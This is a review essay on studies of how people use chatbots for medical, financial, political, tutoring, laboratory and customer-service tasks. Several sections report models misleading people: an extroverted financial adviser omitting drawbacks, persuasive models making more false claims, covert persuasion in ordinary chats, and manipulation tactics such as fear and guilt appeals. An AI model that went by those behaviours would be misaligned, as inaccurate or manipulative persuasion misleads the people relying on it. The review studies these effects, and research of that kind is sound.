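Medical training might reduce the second loss, since a doctor can describe a case properly and recognize a sensible diagnosis, but the early evidence was discouraging. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 randomized trial by Goh and colleagues as evidence that access to a language model did not improve physicians' clinical reasoning. They also mention a study in which physicians with a model did only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one, while the model alone did better than both. Radiologists who read chest X-rays with AI help showed a similar pattern.

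Doctors and patients probably have different difficulties using a model. A physician with a written case can give the model all the relevant facts, so she should leave out less than a patient would. But she also has her own diagnosis and must decide when to abandon it. If she keeps it whenever the model gives a different one, the model can't change her score, however accurate it is.

Students with less experience have gained much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 medical students. Those with a model named the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of students with the model and none without it got the diagnosis right.

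The cases help explain the size of the effect. Students who would never have thought of a rare disease could gain a lot from a suggestion, and they knew enough medicine to see that it fitted. The Oxford participants dealt with common illnesses and had a search engine as the alternative. The comparison suggests that a model is most useful to someone who can't produce the answer but can recognize it, although the trials differ in too many ways to prove this.

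### Newer models

OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o, and the Oxford results may not hold for them. The 2026 studies don't resolve this, because most of those that use newer models leave out the person making the decision.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluated a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Some of these cases involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The test was static, so it couldn't measure whether people would follow the advice.

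Even that figure may depend on how the test was set up. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tried to reproduce high rates of this error with other models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one version, the researchers wrote messages as a patient might and let the models reply freely instead of choosing from fixed options. They found that the exam-style format accounted for part of the measured failure, much as letter-only answers had made models look weaker in ChatBench. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the tested models, also sorted the free replies into categories. They agreed 95% of the time, but a doctor's check would be more convincing.

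There is little evidence about what patients do after talking to a chatbot. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, found that studies of trust in medical chatbots mostly relied on what people said they intended to do. Few observed whether people followed the advice or sought care.

Better medical knowledge alone would probably not have changed the Oxford result for identifying conditions, since the three models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario. They had much more room to improve in choosing what action to take, where they averaged 56% on their own. A newer model could plausibly do better than a search engine if its advice on when to go to hospital were more accurate, its questions covered how the headache began, and its answers put the most urgent possibility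 first. Testing this would require repeating the Oxford trial with a current model. It would also require a new control group, because many search engines now put an AI-written answer at the top of the page.

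## Financial advice and political persuasion: satisfaction, belief and accuracy

Like a patient asking about a headache, someone who asks a chatbot which shares to buy or whether a new tax would work can seldom check the answer during the conversation. It may take years to find out whether the answer was right, and many political questions have no right answer. Researchers can still learn a good deal in both domains if they separately record whether people liked the conversation, whether it changed their minds, and whether the model's claims were accurate, because these measures can move in opposite directions.

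### Two advisers with different personalities

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, recruited 64 people at a university and analyzed the results of 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends. The text implied three preferences without listing them. An AI adviser, which ran on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, first interviewed participants about their preferences. Participants then discussed four stocks with the adviser, one at a time, and ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each. Every participant tried two versions of the adviser.

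A financial expert had scored each stock from 0 to 3 according to how many of the investor's preferences it met. This answer key measures whether a stock suited the investor, not whether it later made money. The researchers compared each participant's ranking with the expert's using Spearman's rank correlation, which for four stocks without ties is

ρ = 1 − (sum of *d*²) / 10

where *d* is the difference between a stock's two ranks. A participant who agrees with the expert except for swapping the top two stocks scores 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. One who reverses the whole order scores −1.

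In the first experiment, 29 people compared a generic adviser with one that used information from the interview. The average correlation was 0.11 for the generic adviser and 0.31 for the personalized one. For the personalized adviser, the correlation was 0.48 when it had correctly identified most of the investor's preferences and −0.23 when it hadn't. Participants may account for some of that difference, since those who understood their investor well probably gave clearer answers in the interview and also ranked the stocks better. Participants didn't notice the personalization. They rated the statement "The advisor understands my needs" 5.76 out of 7 for the generic adviser and 5.72 for the personalized one.

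In the second experiment, 31 people compared two personalized advisers, one with instructions to be extroverted and the other to be conscientious.

| Measure | Conscientious | Extroverted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert's ranking (ρ) | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Willing to use it for decisions (out of 7) | 4.89 | 5.46 |
| Content to rely on it (out of 7) | 5.04 | 5.15 |
| Overall satisfaction (out of 7) | 5.27 | 5.58 |

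The extroverted adviser used more positive words and tended to omit serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one expressed more doubt. People were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, even though their rankings with it were further from the expert's. Arena's voters similarly prefer certain styles.

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people preferred the adviser that gave worse advice. Willingness to use the two advisers differed significantly, although overall satisfaction did not. But they report no significance test for the gap of 0.14 between the two correlations, which could easily be noise. If people ranked four stocks at random, each person's correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.58, and the difference between two averages of 30 people would have a standard error of about 0.15. The study is therefore decent evidence that people don't rate better advice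 more highly, but weak evidence that a cheerful adviser gives worse advice.

### Financial choices with a clearer standard

In a larger experiment, reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two invented index funds, one of which was the correct choice because it was better in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of correct choices rose by more than 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse one, the share fell by almost 30 points. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that there were 3,700 participants and that the fall was from 64% to 34%. Some participants learned that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice, but the University of Bayreuth (2026) reports that this did not measurably reduce the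 chatbot's influence.

The answer key shows that one chatbot helped people and the other cost them money. A measure of influence alone would have made the two look similarly effective.

In most real choices, no option is better on every outcome. In the retirement-savings experiment *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants changed their portfolios substantially in response to a model's recommendations. The changes mainly affected how much risk they took and did not robustly improve returns relative to risk. More risk may suit a 30-year-old with a secure job but be a mistake for someone about to retire, so researchers can't judge whether a change was right without knowing the saver's circumstances.

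Trading records measure outcomes outside the conversation. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, linked what American investors asked an assistant to what they then bought and sold with their own money. Using the assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced "return loss", the expected return an investor gives up by diversifying too little for the risk she takes, by an average of 0.43 percentage points. However, investors chose when to start using the assistant, and some may have started because they had already decided to reorganize their portfolios. Baldinger compared people who adopted it at different times, which reduces but does not eliminate this problem.

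As in the Oxford medical trial, the quality of the advice depends on what people type. MIT Sloan (2026) describes research in which prompts from more financially literate people produced advice that led to greater simulated wealth.

### Measuring a change of mind without an answer key

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. They tested 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, on 707 political issues. Each participant rated three statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was their attitude score. The researchers randomly assigned most participants to talk to a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again. The persuasive conversations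 lasted nine minutes on average, with about seven messages from each side.

In an invented example, the persuaded group and the control group both start with an average score of 40 for a cap on rents. Afterwards the persuaded group averages 52 and the control group 42. The effect of the conversation is

52 − 42 = 10 points

The control group's two-point rise might come from participants thinking about rents for the first time in months. Because participants were randomly assigned to the groups, such influences should affect both equally, and subtracting the control group's rise removes them.

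Adjusting for the earlier scores makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in final scores is between people who disagreed from the start. If the final scores have a standard deviation of 30 and each group has 1,000 people, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the earlier and final scores have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance and cuts the standard error to 0.8 points.

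The researchers compare each participant's later opinion with their earlier one and with the control group's scores, so they don't have to decide whether capping rents is a good idea. ChatBench's moral questions, by contrast, needed an answer key based on what most people thought. The result measures how far people's opinions moved, but not whether they moved towards a better view or a worse one.

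Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained at a follow-up a month later, which makes it less likely that the whole effect came from participants reporting a change just to please the researchers.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked the accuracy of what the models had told people. GPT-4o picked out 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search scored each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. A claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. Two professional fact-checkers also scored 198 messages for accuracy, and their scores correlated at 0.84 with the model's.

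That is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it is less certain how well the software judged other models. A high correlation also doesn't rule out scores that are consistently too harsh or too lenient.

The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this strategy raised the number of checkable claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but only 62% of the claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

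Other changes to the models also affected both measures. In the table, changes in persuasion are in points on the attitude scale, and changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models: software picks the reply it predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models: extra training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
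| Large Llama model: instruction to make up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

More persuasive versions were usually less accurate, but false claims don't seem to have made them more persuasive. Telling Llama to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, and extra training made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. It is more likely that models persuade by making many claims and get more of them wrong when they try to come up with extra ones.

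### Liking, being moved and being told the truth

Suppose a voter enjoys a conversation about rent caps, moves from 30 to 45 on the scale, and gives the chatbot five stars, although a third of its claims were false. Her rating might mean that she had a pleasant time, found the argument convincing, or thought she had learned something. It doesn't reflect the false claims, because she doesn't know about them.

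A later set of experiments measured satisfaction, belief and accuracy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people talk to either a model or a human persuader without telling them which. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, shifted people's views 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. Participants also rated how much they enjoyed the conversation, how much they learned, and whether their partner had "lied or made things up".

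These first-person ratings gave the researchers some information about persuasion but almost none about whether the claims were true. When the researchers limited the models to messages of human length and speed, attitude change fell by 4.2 points. Ratings of how much people had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points out of 100, and enjoyment fell by about 6. But the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that they had been lied to. False claims were also associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as true ones were.

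Another experiment supports Ibrahim and colleagues' point that finding manipulative language in a reply doesn't establish that the reply manipulated anyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, the model was told to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, while in another it was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic in the first condition and 8.8% in the second, but it was about equally successful in both. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion.

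Akbulut and colleagues used the same basic design for policy, finance and health. In the finance version, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, talked to the model, and divided it again. Others read cards that argued for one side instead of talking to the model. Compared with the cards, the model had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, where people also found it less helpful and more repetitive. But the effect sizes are only comparable across domains if the cards were equally persuasive in each, and the health cards were unusually persuasive, which would make the model look weaker there.

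### Petitions and ordinary conversations

A change in attitude may not lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The first of these experiments compared 15 combinations of model and prompting method. A combination's effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with its effect on signing (0.05). How much people said they had learned correlated strongly with the change in support (0.87) but not with the change in signing (−0.15).

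The correlations with signing are imprecise because they rest on only 15 data points, but the split has a plausible explanation. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did, and who could therefore sign without changing their minds.

All these participants were paid to discuss a topic that researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and randomly divided 3,160 regular users into three groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Over eight weeks, this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard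 deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation that another group had at the end.

The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the first group never had a conversation that mentioned it. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it still averaged only about 0.06 standard deviations per person.

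Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots. That seems right for covert persuasion, though they tested only one issue, and the chatbot had instructions to mention it in passing, at most once per session. Survey experiments measure how persuasive a conversation is once it happens, while the field experiment also captures how often it happens.

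### What only the user can judge

User ratings still have value. An expert can say that a fund is volatile, but only the investor knows whether she could watch it lose a third of its value without selling. A portfolio she abandons in the first bad month is a poor one for her, even if it looks ideal in theory. Baldinger's return loss also doesn't measure whether someone avoids oil companies on principle. In politics, too, people are the best judges of whether a conversation left them feeling respected or pressured, and they may reasonably object to being pushed towards a conclusion, even when the claims used are accurate.

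Ratings are more useful when the questions are specific. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) describes a survey that presented the same facts and recommendation in three writing styles, with separate questions about readability, fit with the situation, trust and other qualities. Because the substance was the same, differences in ratings between the styles can't come from better or worse recommendations. The survey didn't involve a conversation, but researchers could ask the same questions after one.

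Takayanagi and colleagues' study was a hard test for ratings of this kind because its participants were role-playing, as in the Oxford trial. Someone who has spent five minutes pretending to want dividends may not notice when the advice doesn't take that preference into account.

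## Tutoring and laboratory work: results measured after the conversation

Tutoring and laboratory work show whether a chatbot's help was good sooner than investing does, where it may take years to find out. Researchers can measure how a student does on her first exam without the chatbot, or whether a laboratory beginner's sample passes inspection. These results can be measured only outside the chat, and they often differ from what a reader of the conversation would expect.

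### Two AI tutors in a Turkish high school

For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in fall 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without notes, laptops or AI. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice work and the exam both counted towards students' grades, and independent graders marked them.

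The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in the practice part. The control group had course notes and a textbook. The other two groups could also chat with GPT-4. One used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Its prompt contained the problem and an instruction to act as a tutor. The other used GPT Tutor, whose prompt also contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers, along with an instruction to give hints but never the full solution.

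The table gives the control group's average marks, and those marks plus the estimated effect of each tutor.

| | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help available | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks but had no detectable effect on exam marks.

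In a survey straight after each exam, students who had used GPT Base didn't report learning less or doing worse than the control group did. Their answers were slightly but not significantly more pessimistic, so they may have sensed a little of the harm. The evidence of misjudgment is firmer for GPT Tutor, whose users thought they had done significantly better on the exam although their marks were no higher. Both groups were also willing to give up two to four more minutes of exam time than the control group in return for access to AI.

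### Why checkable answers didn't help

A student can often check a chatbot's answer to a mathematics problem by substituting it back into the equation. She can't check in the same way whether she has learned the method, because the chatbot is there to supply it. She also has no way of knowing how she would have done without the chatbot. The developers in METR's study had the same problem, and they misjudged how much time AI had saved them.

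Independent graders marked the practice problems using a marking scheme, and students with GPT Base still scored well above those with only the textbook. These marks validly measure how many problems students could solve with help. They do not measure learning, and better raters would not have changed that. CheckMate's helpfulness scale, which rates help with solving the problem at hand, could mislead in the same way.

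Bastani and colleagues found signs that students were copying. The most common opening message to GPT Base was a version of "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent that message ten times for each practice problem, GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered students' practice marks, but there was little sign that students did especially badly on the matching exam problems, as they should have if they had absorbed its faulty methods. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as its logical errors did, although students should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch.

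The experiment can't show which of GPT Tutor's features prevented the harm, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in having the correct solutions and in withholding them from students. The exam also came minutes after the practice, so it didn't measure what students remembered a month later.

### Tutoring trials with better results

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Students worked through short units on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Those who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor, and then tried the same question again. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, and a person checked every LearnLM message before it was sent.

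| Correct answers | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65% | 91% | 93% |
| First question of the next unit | 56% | 61% | 66% |

On the second try, students with a human tutor were 26 percentage points ahead of those with a hint. By the next unit, their lead was less than five points. A study that measured only the second try would have made tutoring look far more effective than it was on new material.

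LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next unit was 5.5 points, but the plausible range runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the two may have been equally good. The trial also doesn't show how students would have done with LearnLM alone, because tutors supervised it. They sent 76% of its drafts after changing at most a character or two. Many of their larger changes adjusted the pace, because students who already had the answer were losing patience with further questions.

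LearnLM had instructions to guide students towards finding their own mistakes, much like GPT Tutor. But an ordinary chatbot can also help. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher on another a week later. Nobody could use AI during the tests.

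The results most likely differ from those in Turkey because students used the chatbot differently. The undergraduates most often asked it to explain concepts, and those with access spent a little less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. In the Turkish practice sessions, solving the problem was the exercise, so students who copied an answer skipped the practice. Contractor and Reyes also found that students who had AI do the work for them submitted better essays at first but had no advantage a week later. However, this group was only 9% of AI users, or about seven people.

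The undergraduates with access to AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those without access overestimated it. Students are therefore sometimes right about their own learning, but an evaluator needs a test to tell whether they are.

### When ratings and exam results disagree

A much larger trial also found that satisfaction was a poor guide to learning. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors built their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Classes that received the tools improved by about 0.3 standard deviations on exams taken without AI, relative to classes still waiting for them. The satisfaction results depended on the questionnaire. Course evaluations showed no significant change,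 but in a separate survey of students who had used the tools, 16 times as many said the tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse.

Expert opinion has similar limits. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 2,383 people took a practice test for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, had an hour of tutoring, and took a second test without help. A control group watched unrelated videos. Across 13 AI tutors, people gained about six percentage points more than the control group, and about as much as people taught by expert human tutors. When other experts compared the models' lesson plans, some models that ranked low on teaching still produced gains that matched those of human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies helped, because in the mathematics part of the exam faster replies were associated with more messages and more correct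 practice. But no group practised alone, so some of the gain may have come from doing more problems rather than from being taught.

Recent results are mixed. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts a similar college result with tentative evidence that a little AI practice may help struggling middle schoolers. One trial can't settle whether AI tutoring works, because the term covers many different tools and ways of using them.

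### Beginners in a real laboratory

In biology, researchers worry that a good tutor could teach dangerous skills. Language models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but these tests don't involve handling equipment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks, with safety training but no technical instruction. A randomly chosen half could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The others had the internet without AI. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

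The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was significant. Growing cells came closest to significance, with 69% of people with AI succeeding compared with 55% of those without it.

Participants with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The participants with AI probably became more realistic because, unlike the Turkish students, they repeatedly saw their work fail. They were still slightly ahead on four of the five tasks, so their growing doubts don't prove that AI was useless. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument.

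### What a trial can detect when few people succeed

A result that is not significant can mean that AI made no difference or that the trial was too small to detect a difference. A trial's statistical power is its chance of producing a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Power depends on how many people take part and how many succeed.

In an invented example, AI doubles people's chance of success on two tasks. Each trial has 100 people with AI and 100 without it.

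| Invented task | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 30 | 60 | about 40 |
| Harder | 3 | 6 | about 750 |

The last column is the group size that gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It comes from a standard approximation,

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. For the harder task, this is 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0564) / 0.0009, or about 745.

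On the easier task, a gap of 30 successes is very unlikely to be luck. On the harder one, two groups with identical chances would differ by three or more successes about 40% of the time. Even though AI doubles the true success rate, the group with AI would do no better than the group without it in about one trial in five.

Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial for an easier task, expecting 18.8% of people to complete the core set without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

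The trial did rule out the largest effect its designers had considered. Four of the 77 beginners with AI succeeded, so the true success rate for this group is unlikely to be above about 13%, far below the 40% the designers had planned for.

Recording partial progress makes better use of such a trial because every participant contributes information, not only the nine who finished. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with AI completed the step than of the other group. These 21 results overlap, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. An analysis of all the tasks combined, which the researchers had not planned in advance, suggested that AI makes success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but the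 trial doesn't establish it.

### Trials that take longer than a model lasts

A laboratory can run a static test on the day a new model comes out, but these trials took much longer. The biology trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, and participants attended 37 on average, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before it ended, the second four days before the last session. The paper appeared six months later. The Turkish experiment took place in 2023, but its results first appeared in July 2024 and were published in a journal in 2025. By the time the LearnLM trial's results came out, Google had added the model's teaching abilities to Gemini and was advising others to use Gemini instead.

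*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) calls the wait for evidence "evaluation lag" and changes to the product in the meantime "intervention drift". Because of both, a sound result may describe a tool that nobody uses any more.

Today's models would solve nearly all of the school problems that GPT Base answered with 51% accuracy, but GPT Base's mistakes do not seem to have caused most of the harm. Students who copy an answer skip the same practice whether or not the answer is correct, so a more accurate chatbot might do just as much damage. Researchers need to test this with a current model, but there is no reason to assume that better models have solved the problem.

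The laboratory result is more likely to have changed, because models in the trial often gave wrong technical details on one of the core tasks and newer ones may not. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it offers only weak reassurance about what beginners could do with models from late 2026.

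Faster trials are possible but involve tradeoffs. Northcutt and colleagues added new models while their study was running and tested people immediately after tutoring. They argue that a long study of what people remember would go out of date before they could publish it. Sessions with the AI tutors cost between 7 cents and $21 in computing, compared with $75 an hour for a human tutor. Harrison and colleagues propose small randomized trials that schools repeat as products change. In their four-week trial of Medly, an AI science tutor, students who used it scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised in their usual way. But 31% of students never took the final test, and more of these students were in the control group, which could have biased the comparison.

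Long trials are still needed to find out whether gains last. *One Click Away* describes a two-year experiment with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies in November that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Readers can compare such studies across generations of models only if each study reports which model version students used, what instructions the model had, and how long after the last conversation students took the test.

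## Customer service: simulated users compared with real people

The trials in schools and laboratories took months, but a simulated user can complete hundreds of conversations in a day. Many tests of customer service agents therefore use simulated customers. When researchers had real people do the same tasks, they found that simulated customers are more polite and cooperative, and usually make an agent look more successful than real people do. Simulators are useful for comparing many models cheaply, but they don't predict results with real people well enough to replace them in testing.

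### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Sierra, is a widely used customer service test with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, one language model plays a customer with private instructions, and the model under test plays the company's agent. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing database records.

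In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she can't do both. Her instructions are to find out how much each option would save and choose the larger amount. They also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief". The return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle.

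When the conversation ends, software calculates a score,

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

where each part is either 0 or 1. The first part is 1 only if the final database matches the single correct outcome, which here means returning the bottle and nothing else, with the refund going to the right credit card. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". The conversation can take any route to that result, and nobody has to rate it.

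A pass doesn't guarantee good service. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that processes the return without asking Mei to confirm it would break the shop's policy and still score 1. A good agent can also fail because of a badly written task. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failures by GPT-4o and traced four to errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then corrected.

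### Why use a simulated customer

The most obvious reason to simulate users is cost. In 2024 a retail conversation cost about 61 cents, including 23 cents for the simulated customer. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid $5.33 to $6.50 per conversation for people to work with a chatbot on mathematics problems and documents, while their best simulated users cost about 10 cents per conversation.

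Simulated customers can also repeat a task without remembering it. Yao and colleagues used this to measure consistency with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%, and a pass^8 of zero. GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. A company serving thousands of customers would want to know this, and it is hard to measure with people, who can't make the same request eight times as if each were the first.

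### 451 people play the customer

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three people did each task, with the same instructions a simulator would get, and then filled in a survey. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer, and used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

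The User-Sim Index summarizes how closely each simulator resembled people by averaging six scores out of 100. Four cover customers' behavior: their communication style, how much information they give and when, how they handle uncertainty and ask questions, and how they react when something goes wrong. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the simulators' survey answers with people's.

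Each behavior score averages several measures of overlap. If a behavior has the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, then

overlap = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. The overlap is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or about 7. The table also gives the overlap for three other measures.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Overlap |
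|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Contains a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Proposes a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The formula penalizes the same percentage-point difference more when a behavior is rare. Values of 1% and 3% have an overlap of 50, while 49% and 51% have an overlap of 98. The formula also compares averages, so a simulator that is always moderately polite could match a population of very polite and very rude people.

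The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, so ordinary variation between people explains only part of the simulator's shortfall. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 61.7.

Transcripts from two tasks show the difference. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences and apologized for not having the order number. It finished in three turns, and the person took eight. In another task, where the customer and agent had mixed up two bookings, the person twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o politely told the agent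 to add three bags to the booking in question.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini act more like a real customer by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. They tried only one such prompt, so a better one may exist.

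### Did the agent succeed?

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. The rate was lower with the four models specially trained to imitate people or users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

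Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated customers create an "easy mode" by volunteering information and cooperating when the agent makes mistakes. That is probably part of the explanation, but the participants' role-playing may be another. If a paid participant overlooks the second request in her instructions, the agent cannot pass. Real customers can be forgetful too, but they don't have to learn what they want from a script. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen out participants who had played their part badly, which should have reduced this problem but not eliminated it.

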